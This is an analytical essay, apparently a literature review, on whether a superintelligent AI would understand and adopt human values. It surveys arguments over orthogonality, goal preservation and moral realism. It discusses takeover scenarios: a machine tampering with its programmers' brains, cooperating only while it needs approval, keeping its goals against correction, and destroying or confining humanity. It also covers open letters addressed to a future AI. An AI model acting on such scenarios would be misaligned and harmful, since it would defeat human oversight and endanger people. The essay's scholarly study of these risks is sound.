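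The essay's main argument is that programmers have to write an AI's goals at the start, when neither they nor the AI can say precisely what people value. They begin with a limited machine, often called a seed AI, which improves itself until it is superintelligent. The superintelligence can describe human values very well, but it got its goals from the seed AI, and goal preservation gives it a reason to keep them.

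Bensinger argues that even an instruction to do what people really mean, as soon as the seed AI is clever enough to work that out, must be expressed in terms the seed can already use. Programmers would have to supply signs by which it could recognise what people really mean, and if one sign were slightly off, the machine would improve itself in the wrong direction. The finished superintelligence could point out the mistake, but the programmers could not consult it before they built it.

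Bensinger conceded part of Hibbard's point. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, he allowed that it may make no sense to talk about a superintelligence too dumb to understand human values. But he wrote that it does make sense to talk about an AI smart enough to design better AIs but too dumb to understand human values. Another commenter objected that Bensinger was assuming engineers would isolate the AI's goals from everything it learned later. The commenter argued that if engineers let the AI's moral sense develop with the rest of its mind, it should get better at morality as it gets better at everything else.

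The timing argument depends on the assumption that a machine's goals form before it understands human values. If it understood those values while it was still weak enough to correct, its developers might be able to tie its goals to that understanding. Language models have since made this possibility a subject of active dispute.

### The Maverick Nanny

Loosemore (2014) set out his case at length the following year in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The title refers to a scenario described by the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which a computer told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore asks readers to imagine the programmers telling the machine that its reasoning can go wrong, that a design error has led it to a plan they never intended, and that the drip is an example. The scenario works only if the machine answers that it doesn't care.

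He thought no superintelligence could give that answer and remain coherent. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning is fallible. Its concepts are often vague, new evidence can overturn what it believes, and limited resources force it to cut its searches short.
2. The programmers' protest is strong evidence that the reasoning behind the drip has gone wrong.
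3. A machine that goes ahead regardless is treating its own conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
4. Such a machine knows that it is fallible and acts as if it were not.
5. A machine with this contradiction at its core could not become intelligent enough to be a threat.

Loosemore's argument does not depend on the machine having morals, and the charge that he was treating machines like people irritated him. He says he is only asking for logical consistency.

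Loosemore blamed the scenarios on a narrow picture of how machines think. He argued that writers on AI risk imagine a system that reasons with explicit statements, stores its goals as statements too, and picks the plan with the highest score. He favoured a design closer to neural networks, which he called swarm relaxation. Its many small elements, which often have no clear meaning individually, adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. The goals would be spread through the same network, so one badly worded statement could not control the system's behaviour. He said that there were no working general intelligences of the first kind, while the world's roughly seven billion people were all examples of the second. He predicted that a machine of the first kind would notice the flaw in its design and rebuild itself as the second.

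Yudkowsky had considered a check in which the machine asks its programmers whether a plan is what they meant, but he warned that a machine trying to maximise their satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asked why it would rewire their brains before asking their permission. He accused Yudkowsky of quietly ranking efficiency above the check and thought a designer could easily reverse the order. He has a point, since a rule to ask first is different from a goal of hearing "yes", and only the goal gives the machine a reason to tamper with the people who answer. The difference helps only if engineers can ensure the machine ends up with the rule.

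Loosemore added his most interesting argument in a revised version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He argues that if the machine ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip, it has probably ignored evidence on other occasions too. It would have spent "its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt", and he asks how it could then have become superintelligent.

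### A museum kept in the dark

Critics answered that Loosemore had confused beliefs with goals. The comment *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* agrees that the doctrine is "completely crazy" but denies that Yudkowsky holds it. On Yudkowsky's view, the machine believes the protest and concludes that its programmers regret the goal they gave it. It carries on because they programmed it to make people happy, not to do what programmers want. A second commenter suggested that Loosemore was really objecting to "value infallibility", since a machine can doubt any of its beliefs without treating its goal as possibly mistaken.

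Suppose curators ask a machine to keep a museum's watercolours safe. Light fades paint, so the machine seals the galleries and switches off the lamps. The curators protest that they wanted people to see the pictures. If the machine's goal is to do what the curators want, it has misunderstood them and should open the doors. A machine with that goal would be as badly broken as Loosemore thinks if it ignored the protest, and one that regularly made such mistakes would not achieve much.

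Now suppose that training has left the machine with the goal of keeping the paint from fading. The protest gives it information about the curators but none about paint. It can believe every word they say, admit that it may be wrong about the chemistry, and leave the lamps off without contradicting itself. Premise 2 of Loosemore's argument fails here because the error was in setting the machine's goal, not in the machine's reasoning about how to achieve it.

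The same division applies to the paperclip maximiser. Hibbard and Loosemore are right to find it implausible that a machine would melt down a city because it thought a factory owner who ordered paperclips wanted that. A machine clever enough to defeat the city's defences would know the owner didn't. But their objection doesn't apply to a machine that knows the owner would be horrified and whose only goal is to make paperclips.

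Loosemore's question about the machine's childhood is harder to answer. Why would a system learn chemistry, engineering and human psychology so well and still end up with such a crude goal? Part of the answer is that experience corrects false beliefs much more reliably than it corrects goals. If the museum's machine has the wrong theory of how pigments fade, its predictions will fail and it can improve the theory. Its goal makes no predictions, so no observation can show that the goal is false. Bensinger similarly writes that it is easy to reward a machine for reasoning better about reality, but hard to reward it for increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas.

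People correct machines whose behaviour they dislike, so curators would soon correct one that kept sealing galleries. But a machine might, like Bostrom's pi-calculating AI, cooperate only while it needed the curators' approval.

When critics pressed him, Loosemore said he did not call such a machine dumb just because its values conflicted with his own. He thought its goal system would be "spewing out incoherent behaviors all the time". That may be true of some designs. He granted that certain planning systems would behave as the scenarios describe, though he thought they would never learn enough to outsmart humanity. But a machine with the goal of stopping paint from fading would behave fairly consistently. Bensinger's reply therefore answers the charge of incoherence, at least for a machine whose goals never referred to its makers' intentions.

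His point about design is stronger. Bensinger's machine has a definite goal that stays fixed as its knowledge grows, but not every intelligent system has to work that way. In the same discussion, one commenter argued that a machine's real values are whatever process it uses to revise its goals, because every program executes its code. Another replied that a program that crashes has also executed its code, and nobody concludes that it wanted to crash. The second commenter seems right that a program can have code without having a stable goal. In the kind of system Loosemore preferred, learning about the curators might change the machine's goals.

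But a machine's goals might shift in any direction as it learns. It could come to care about visitors enjoying the watercolours, or lose interest in watercolours altogether. To be reassured, the curators would need evidence that its goals tend to move towards what they meant.

### Foolish machines and foolish engineers

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, brought the objection to a much larger audience in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argues that the disaster stories are self-refuting because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains but liable to elementary misunderstandings, and people gifted enough to build it but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. Pinker considers the abilities to weigh conflicting goals and to interpret a speaker's meaning in context part of intelligence, and so not something engineers could forget to include in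 a superintelligence. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him as saying that a system pursuing paperclips while "oblivious to every other goal" would be artificially stupid.

"Oblivious" could describe a machine that is unaware of what people want or one that is indifferent to it. An unaware machine would be stupid, but calling an indifferent one stupid does not make it any less able to run a factory or win a war. Häggström (2019), who had debated Pinker shortly before the book came out, recalled explaining the difference between final and instrumental goals only minutes before Pinker raised an objection that the explanation was meant to head off. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2019) called the threat "completely hypothetical" and complained that his opponent had appealed to authority instead of answering his arguments.

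The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar argument about language. In a podcast debate with the AI researcher Stuart Russell, summarised in *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she argued that a machine that failed to understand what people mean by incomplete instructions would not deserve to be called truly intelligent. She returned to the subject at a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. She and Yann LeCun of Meta argued against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who held that AI research and development poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). One commenter later recalled her saying that a sufficiently intelligent AI "would know what we want".

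Mitchell may well be right that a superintelligent machine would know what people want. Bensinger had assumed this ten years earlier, and the worry he described was about what the machine would do once it knew. Her remark implies safety only if knowing what people want would change what the machine wants, perhaps through moral reflection. The forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that she mainly argued something else, that people were extremely unlikely to be able to build an uncontrollable AI in the foreseeable future.

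The other half of Pinker's argument, about foolish engineers, doesn't depend on what the machine understands. LeCun relied mainly on this half in Toronto, arguing that nobody would be stupid enough to build a dangerous superintelligence without knowing how to control it. He had previously written that a robot willing to destroy everything in its path to fetch a coffee would need makers who were both extremely talented and extremely careless.

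It is not contradictory for talented people to be careless, or to be careful and still miss something. How likely they are to miss it is an engineering question, and the critics reasonably argue that companies don't set out to sell products that ignore their customers. Alexander Kruel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argued that each new generation of AI must be better than its rivals at understanding what humans mean and at doing it, or it will not survive research and the market. Yampolskiy replied that being better does not mean being even very good, as almost all existing software shows. Customers can also judge a machine only by what it does while they are still able to reject it.

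## 2010 to 2024: whether a superintelligence would reason its way to human worth

People sometimes give up a goal because they decide it isn't worth having, as when a barrister leaves a well-paid practice to teach. If a superintelligence could do the same, it might stop making paperclips even though its training had gone wrong and nobody had corrected it. This version of the argument from capability is harder to answer than Hibbard's or Loosemore's because it grants that the machine starts with a bad goal and knows its makers never wanted it. It requires only that the machine think about the goal and conclude that something else matters more.

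### Hume and Kant

Hume thought reason discovers facts and works out how to get what we want, but can't supply a motive by itself. If a thirsty woman learns that her glass contains petrol, she puts it down, but only because she already wants not to be poisoned. Kant thought reason could also rule out some aims. A man who borrows money on a promise he intends to break is relying on other people to keep theirs, and he couldn't consistently want everyone to behave as he does. Kant thought such a man was reasoning badly about what to do, and that a perfectly rational being wouldn't act that way.

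In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered what this disagreement implies for a series of machines, each of which designs a more intelligent successor. If Hume was right, the last machine could have almost any values, however intelligent it was. If Kant was right, and intelligence brings rationality, the machines should become more moral as they become more intelligent. But a later machine might also reject the values it inherited as irrational, so people would find it harder to settle a machine's values in advance, even good ones. Chalmers leaned towards Hume without being certain. He also noted that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that includes morality, and that a machine could be brilliant at physics without this kind of rationality.

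In the same year, Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examined three ways intelligence might make a machine kinder. The machine might treat people well because doing so served its other goals, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged these routes either insufficient or unlikely to work unless designers deliberately prepared for them. Kindness that serves another goal ends when it stops being useful. For example, a machine might spare a city only until it had better weapons. Moral reasoning would have to make the machine value human welfare for its own sake.

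### A goal too complicated to write down

An order to maximise paperclips does not fully specify what counts as a paperclip. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples, C-clamps or paperclips 20 nanometres long would count, and whether something is still a paperclip if nobody is left with paper to clip. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine can't turn every office worker into paperclips. Programmers could not answer all such questions beforehand, so Petersen concludes that the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

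Petersen argues that an agent can correct its final goal by aiming for coherence, which means making its beliefs and aims fit together as well as possible. This is his answer to a problem he calls Hume's dilemma. An agent can learn an instrumental goal by checking whether it serves some further goal. But if the agent corrects its *final* goal by checking it against a standard, that standard seems to have been the real final goal. If it changes the goal without any standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Coherence avoids the dilemma, he argues, because it is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

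People seem to learn final goals in roughly this way. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, readers think his new goal is better as well as different. Scrooge may always have wanted to be happy and merely found a better means, but "be happy" is so vague that working out what it involves is nearly the same task as working out how to achieve it.

Coherence doesn't make anyone good, though. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. So Petersen adds an argument about what unites an agent over time, starting from Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman with the same quirk, Hortense, who schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows she will be horrified on Tuesday and cancel, so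 she might hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. She is plotting against herself, and Petersen thinks this shows that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

Unlike Hortense, who has only one body, a computer program can copy itself or split in two, so there may be no fact about which later program is the same agent. Bostrom suggested that what matters in such cases is the goal that runs from one program to the next, which he called a teleological thread. Petersen extends the thread backwards. A machine that expects its successors to carry on its goal should see that it is carrying on the goals of its predecessors, including its human designers, who wanted paperclips for holding paper. Even if a designer built the machine out of revenge, she inherited goals from other people too, so the machine would find no sharp line between her goals and everybody else's. Petersen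 thinks that trying to fit these conflicting goals together is already ethical reasoning. The wish of the valley's four hundred speakers to run their own festivals would then be among the goals the machine was trying to fit together.

The backward step is the weakest part of the argument. Evolution gave people sexual desire because it led to children, yet people who know this still use contraception. A paperclip maximiser has reason to make its successors pursue paperclips, because that leads to more paperclips. Consulting its designers' purposes would lead to fewer, so it has no reason to consult them unless its goal already refers to what the designers wanted. Training may also settle the details of the goal without any reflection. A system that has learned to score objects as paperclips gives every staple and C-clamp some score, whether or not it has reasoned about what a paperclip is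 for.

Petersen allows one exception. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing to work out, and people "would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, partly because his argument depends on several claims all being true. He doesn't calculate the figure, but as an illustration, six independent claims that were each 82% likely would have about a 30% chance of all being true.

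### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think people who predict catastrophe attribute two different kinds of intelligence to the machine. Their argument doesn't depend on the machine inheriting anyone's purposes. They reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
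3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning that it could cause human extinction.

They accept both premises but read "intelligence" differently in each. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, the broad ability people have, which includes thinking about whether their goals are good. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. Formal models of AI often separate the two by design, since the designer supplies a goal and the system has no procedure for revising it. If the meaning of "intelligence" changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

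So Müller and Cannon try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. A chess program has instrumental intelligence and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to see beyond the board and realise that more computing power, or a dead opponent, would help it win. But an adult also sees beyond the board when she lets a child win so that both of them enjoy the game. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who must keep reassessing what the problem is and may sacrifice a battle to win the war. A machine that could overpower humanity would have to think like the general. They ask why it would not also think about its own goals.

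Their general, however, never stops wanting to win the war, so when she gives up a battle she revises only an instrumental goal. For the example to support the argument, she would have to decide that she is fighting on the wrong side.

Their other illustration is a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Writers on AI risk expect such a machine to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it would do better if it dominated the world, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon then list ten thoughts that, on the same account, it seems unable to have. These include the thoughts that winning by superior play is more honourable than bribery, that the machine is responsible for its actions, that world domination may involve suffering and violate rights, that keeping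 a promise is better than breaking it, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think the line between the two lists is arbitrary.

A machine with general intelligence would stay misaligned only if something kept reflection from improving how it acts. Müller and Cannon consider four possibilities: the machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, able to reflect but never do it, reflect but never revise its goals, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They reply that people sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly, so anyone who expects a superintelligence to be different needs to give an argument.

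Müller and Cannon also consider two ways to repair the standard argument. The first is to say that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could not lead the machine to a better one. They argue that human extinction would then be a "risk" only from the viewpoint of people who happen to dislike it. Häggström, who is sceptical of moral realism, calls this a straw man and says he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost daily. The second is to say that the machine might have moral insight but no moral motivation. Müller and Cannon think this needs a separate defence, and that anyone who provides one no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from AI, but add that they may be wrong and that badly designed instrumental AI could still do very significant damage.

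Their appeal to human reflection also implies that a machine carefully trained to protect the valley could reconsider and build the dam. On Blackman's podcast episode *Existentialist Risk*, the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that an AI with general intelligence would have the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values people gave it.

### Why a paperclip goal might survive reflection

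Häggström (2021) replied to Müller and Cannon within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. The paper considers their four possibilities and immediately dismisses two. He argues that an AI that couldn't reflect on its goals wouldn't be a superintelligence. He also argues that a superintelligence couldn't revise its goals and fail to act on the new ones, because he uses "goals" to mean whatever an AI acts towards.

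He grants that a superintelligence might sometimes reflect on its final goal, but he thinks how often this would happen is an open question and may depend on its design. Timing also matters, because if the Go machine first wonders whether Go is worthwhile after it has covered the Earth with computers, it will already have destroyed the valley.

For Häggström, the main question is whether a superintelligence that reflected on its goals would change them. Goal preservation suggests that it rarely would. If a paperclip maximiser considered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would still judge "better" by the number of paperclips.

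The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips. The goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that".

He does describe one case in which the machine would change its goal. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. The captor reads the machine's source code, so the machine can't fool it. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the machine obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in northern Sweden. The machine rewrites its goal because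 it calculates that obeying leads to more paperclips.

This is a real change of final goal, and afterwards the machine sincerely works to preserve ecosystems. But it made the change for the sake of paperclips, and a captor that wanted bottle tops could have made it collect bottle tops instead. Häggström adds that the bargain works under the two classical theories of rational choice but apparently not under a newer one, functional decision theory, whose developers designed it partly to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail.

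He also has an answer to the two lists of thoughts. A claim is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. Any claim that people can consider is weakly accessible to a superintelligence. The same isn't true of strong accessibility, because greater intelligence also helps an agent avoid believing falsehoods. A small child might conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, but an astronomer couldn't. So if the Go machine never concludes that killing all humans has "negative utility", that may be because the claim is false in the machine's terms. If utility means games of Go won, killing everyone has zero utility as long as it doesn't change the number of wins.

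| Claim | Can the Go machine consider it? | Would it conclude that it is true? | Would that change its plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't win if someone switches it off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The moon is made of green cheese | Yes | No | No |
| Killing all humans lowers its number of wins, even when the number of wins stays the same | Yes | No | No |
| Killing all humans lowers the world's total of pleasure minus suffering | Yes | Yes | No |

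The important claim is the one about pleasure and suffering. The machine understands and believes it but carries on because its goal is about Go. Müller and Cannon were therefore wrong if they thought the standard account required the machine to be incapable of moral thoughts. The claim about wins is a less convincing reading of what they wrote, because people who say that killing everyone would be bad don't mean that it would be bad for someone's record at Go.

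Häggström also suggests that people try out one life goal after another because they lack clear insight into what they want, and that a machine that knew its goal would not need to do this. His nearest human example of such single-mindedness is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. The comparison is not exact, because the addict may well wish he didn't want heroin, while a paperclip maximiser would not wish to stop wanting paperclips.

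### What would have to be true for morality to bind the machine

Häggström recognises that he has so far defined "better" by the machine's own goal, and that an objective standard might exist instead. He says that three conditions must all be met for that standard to restrain any superintelligence.

1. Moral realism is true, so some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what those truths are.
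3. Moral internalism is true in a very strong form, so that any such agent that knows what is right is compelled to do it.

He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. The second and third conditions correspond to the two disputed steps in the argument from capability.

If all three conditions hold, most of his earlier reasoning fails, and he admits that his answer to Lindenfors has "a bit of circularity to it". He had said that if a machine gave up paperclips for something worthier, it had never really had the goal of maximising them. This assumes that a superintelligence could have that goal and keep it, which is false if the Tall Order is true. He has shown that Müller and Cannon need the Tall Order, or something close to it, but not that it is false. He is sceptical of it, and thinks that uncertainty about it lowers the risk of catastrophe but doesn't eliminate that risk.

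There are also possibilities between the Tall Order and the orthogonality thesis. Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that one could think of a machine's goal as a point that moves as the machine reflects. The point can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, and always ends up in the same place if the Tall Order is right. But there might be a limited number of resting places, just as rain on a range of hills drains into one of several lakes. Designers then couldn't give a superintelligence any goal they liked, but they could try to start it with one that would lead to the resting place they wanted.

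### An expert in ethics who doesn't care

It seems natural to expect intelligence and decency to go together. In a summary of his work, the philosopher Leonard Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. The philosopher Peter Railton offers a more detailed argument, based partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, engineers couldn't easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence, and a superintelligence would be likely, though not certain, to be moral.

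Dung (2024) replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from *goals*, not from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might give the best answers to every question about what it ought to do without wanting to act on them. This is a good answer to anyone who infers moral concern from skill at moral reasoning. It is less effective against Railton, whose hypothesis is about how minds develop. Learning to understand the world might usually produce moral concern even though the two are logically distinct. But the evidence from psychopaths may not apply to machines, because it comes from humans, who learn about the world and about morality while growing up among other people.

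Dung also argues that moral internalism would offer less protection than it seems to. Philosophers would call a professor of ethics an amoralist if she gave excellent moral advice but felt no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that she sincerely judges anything to be right. On their view, when she says "ought", she is only reporting how other people use the word, as an atheist might call a river sacred because pilgrims bathe in it. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalism would imply that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

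This is a problem for anyone who relies on the Tall Order. If knowing that killing is wrong just means being able to answer moral questions correctly, a superintelligence would surely know it but might not care. If it means making a judgement that itself motivates the agent, then anything that knows killing is wrong will care, but intelligence alone may not be enough to know it. The argument from capability needs a sense of "know" in which a superintelligence must know that killing is wrong and must be motivated by that knowledge. Kant's followers think there is one, but they would have to show that a machine without this knowledge would also be worse at planning, science or something else it needs to overpower humanity.

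*Against Coercion* (November 2026) runs into the same difficulty. It argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objectively right values whatever its designers want. But a paperclip maximiser that ignored those values would not count as a genuine moral agent, and it would be just as dangerous. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) removes one obstacle for the optimists by distinguishing moral intentions from moral feelings. A machine could intend to help the homeless without feeling compassion for them, but it would still need a source for that intention.

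In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of philosophers who specialise in these questions accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Many internalists accept only a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or in which other motives can outweigh the moral one. A superintelligence might not meet that condition, or its other motives might outweigh its moral one.

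Dung thinks that AI research gives some direct support to the orthogonality thesis. Engineers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system gets a numerical reward for some results and learns to obtain more of it. The same methods can make a system very good at earning almost any reward, including arbitrary ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Dung leaves open whether an equally arbitrary reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only certain rewards could, intelligence would put some limits on goals. Those limits might have nothing to do with morality, since a machine might need curiosity but not kindness to become a superintelligence.

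### Whether a rational machine has to keep its goal

Häggström and Dung both rely on goal preservation, which Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) later disputed in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality, which means taking suitable means to the goals one has, doesn't require an agent to keep those goals. A machine can take the means to making paperclips while that is its goal, but has no reason to take them once it has abandoned the goal. It therefore never fails to pursue a goal it has, so giving one up breaks no rule of instrumental rationality. Southan and colleagues distinguish this from ends-rationality, which means choosing one's goals for good reasons, and point out that people who predict disaster usually assume only the instrumental kind.

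If they are right, a superintelligence would not be irrational merely for dropping its paperclip goal. But that doesn't make it likely to drop the goal, since it would still want paperclips when it made the decision. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires, and found that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires. Because this is a bias and not a requirement, some machines' goals could still drift, but a machine that stopped valuing paperclips would need some further reason to start valuing people.

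### Moral truths that don't favour people

If all three of Häggström's conditions hold, a superintelligence would discover the true morality and act on it. People would then be safe only if that morality favoured keeping them.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers a case in which a superintelligence acts on the true morality and still destroys humanity. He supposes that this morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, so the right act is always the one that leads to the most pleasure, minus suffering. The superintelligence would then convert as much matter as it could into hedonium, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram each second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would turn their atoms into hedonium too. It would give full weight to the pleasure people take in their festivals and songs, but would find that the same matter could produce far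 more.

Bostrom proposed a compromise in which the machine would convert almost everything it could reach into hedonium but set aside the Milky Way for people and other animals. About a hundred billion galaxies would remain for hedonium, so the reserve would reduce the possible pleasure by roughly one part in a hundred billion. People could build civilisations in the reserve that lasted for billions of years. In the terms used earlier, this could be free continuation on an enormous scale.

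But the people who would benefit from the compromise might not be able to arrange it. A machine that always did what hedonistic utilitarianism required would refuse to set the reserve aside, because doing so would mean a vast loss of pleasure. Häggström points out that people could choose the compromise only if the Tall Order were at least partly false, so that the machine's makers could still give it values other than the true ones. In this case humanity would be safer if moral truth did not determine what the machine did.

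Müller and Cannon say that the claim that human extinction is ethically best "has some arguments speaking in its favour", for instance within an evolutionary framework. They don't advocate extinction, and they note that it might come about without harming anyone, for example if people stopped having children. They add that if extinction were the best outcome, we should probably not call it a risk.

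Moral reflection might also undermine human values without replacing them with a grand theory. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that human moral beliefs may have little to do with moral truth if they evolved because they helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce. An AI that started out with human values might revise them drastically if it found such an argument persuasive. The Oxford University Press essay on what superintelligences might value adds that a machine designed to be friendly could one day conclude that people don't matter and reluctantly set them aside for some higher purpose.

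So the effect of moral truth on the danger depends on two separate probabilities. Let p be the probability that Häggström's three conditions hold, and r the probability that the true morality, if they do hold, would lead the machine to end humanity. Let q be the probability that a superintelligence would end humanity if the conditions don't hold. Then

risk = (1 − p) × q + p × r

If q is 50%, p is 30% and r is 10%, the risk falls from 50% to 38%. If r is 70%, it rises to 56%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that more confidence in moral realism should reassure people only if they expect a machine that follows the true morality to treat them better than an indifferent one would.

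Most people expect the true morality to forbid killing everyone, because they are more confident that this is wrong than they are in any theory that implies otherwise. They may be right, and a superintelligence might share their confidence. But a morality that protected people might still do little to protect their culture. If only their happiness mattered, the superintelligence could flood the valley, move the four hundred speakers somewhere they would be happier, and let their language die out. The language would be safe only if the true morality also gave weight to the language itself, or to the speakers' right to decide its future.

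## 2017 to 2025: practical reasons an indifferent AI might keep people or their records

Several writers have hoped that a superintelligence would spare people for practical reasons. A landowner who cares nothing for bats may still leave a roost alone if destroying it could bring a fine, or if she might one day want the bats to eat her mosquitoes. Similar reasoning could apply even to a paperclip maximiser with no moral insight or goodwill, as long as it expected keeping people, or records of them, to result in more paperclips.

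### Letters to a future machine

Some of these writers addressed the AI directly. In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed deterring a hostile AI by making it doubt whether the world around it was real. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2017) offered about forty arguments for sparing humanity. He wrote for a "young AI", one that has passed human level but is still improving itself and can make mistakes. He expected such an AI to read everything people had written about AI, and worried that much of it amounted to advice on how to take over the world. He estimated about a 1% chance that his message would make a dangerous AI safer.

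In 2023 the economist James Miller and three co-authors, Alexander Miller, Häggström and Yampolskiy, wrote an open letter to a future superintelligence. Häggström and Yampolskiy had already argued that intelligence alone wouldn't make a machine kind. The four assumed a reader that neither loved nor hated people, so they appealed mainly to its interests. Chakrabarti (2025) revised their letter, extended the plea to the rest of life on Earth, and added an argument about human culture.

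One reader told Turchin that arguments from someone pleading for his life are weak evidence, because he would make them whether or not they were true. Turchin replied that analysing an argument is still better than discounting it because of who makes it. A superintelligence could do the analysis itself, so the letters will help only if sparing people would serve its goals.

### Keeping options open

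All three letters rely on option value, the benefit of not closing off a choice one may want later. Turchin points out that killing everyone would be hard to undo, while a machine that spares humanity today can still kill everyone next century. In the meantime it will presumably learn a great deal, and it might discover a use for people. Miller and his co-authors add that recreating humanity would probably take a lot of resources, and that the recreated people would have little reason to trust the machine.

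Alex Beyman, who wrote a rebuttal to their letter, noted that they gave no calculation showing that recreating people would take more resources than keeping them. Feeding and housing nearly eight billion people takes a lot of resources.

The comparison depends on three numbers, and nobody knows what they would really be. Suppose the machine would need 100 units of resources to keep humanity and 1,000 to recreate it, and there is a 5% chance it will ever need people. If it destroys them, the expected amount needed to bring them back is 5% of 1,000, or 50 units, which is less than 100, so it destroys them. If the chance is 20%, the expected amount rises to 200, and the machine keeps them.

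Good records change the result again. If brain scans and DNA samples cut the resources needed to recreate people from 1,000 units to 100, the expected use falls to 20 units even when the chance of needing people is 20%. The machine then has a reason to scan everyone and destroy them. This is a problem for the letters, because a machine that prepared to grant their fallback request would have less reason to grant the main one. Miller and his co-authors ask a machine determined to kill people to make sure first that it can bring them back. In a longer version of his message, Turchin (2021) asks it to kill people reversibly, by freezing their brains or at least scanning them.

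The option value of keeping people also runs out. One reader of the 2023 letter, answering in the role of a maximiser, said it would probably keep people around until it knew they weren't useful, but would eventually be clever enough to know. People would then be safe only if they had turned out to be useful.

Beyman's other objection was that a few thousand people would be enough to keep the human species available for later use, just as conserving three-toed sloths doesn't require a billion of them. Beyman suggested housing these people in a space station, where the machine could switch off the life support or release sedatives if they caused trouble. It would have a motive to confine them because people left free on Earth might build a rival AI. Beyman hoped for mercy but thought people had no right to demand it, given how they treat other animals.

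Such a colony would keep only a tiny sample of humanity alive, under the machine's management. If the machine chose 4,000 people at random from eight billion, the chance that at least one came from the valley with the endangered language would be about 1 in 5,000. It would more likely choose people for their genetic variety, which has little to do with their languages or songs.

Chakrabarti argues for keeping far more people than that. Perhaps only a few people ever produce highly original theories or works of art, but billions of others sustain the civilisation in which they can do it. People may also handle information in a way that complements the machine's own. If so, a small captive colony would lose most of what made humans useful, and the machine would do better to leave a large and varied civilisation running. This is the only argument in the letters for keeping living culture itself,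 and it favours letting that culture continue almost freely.

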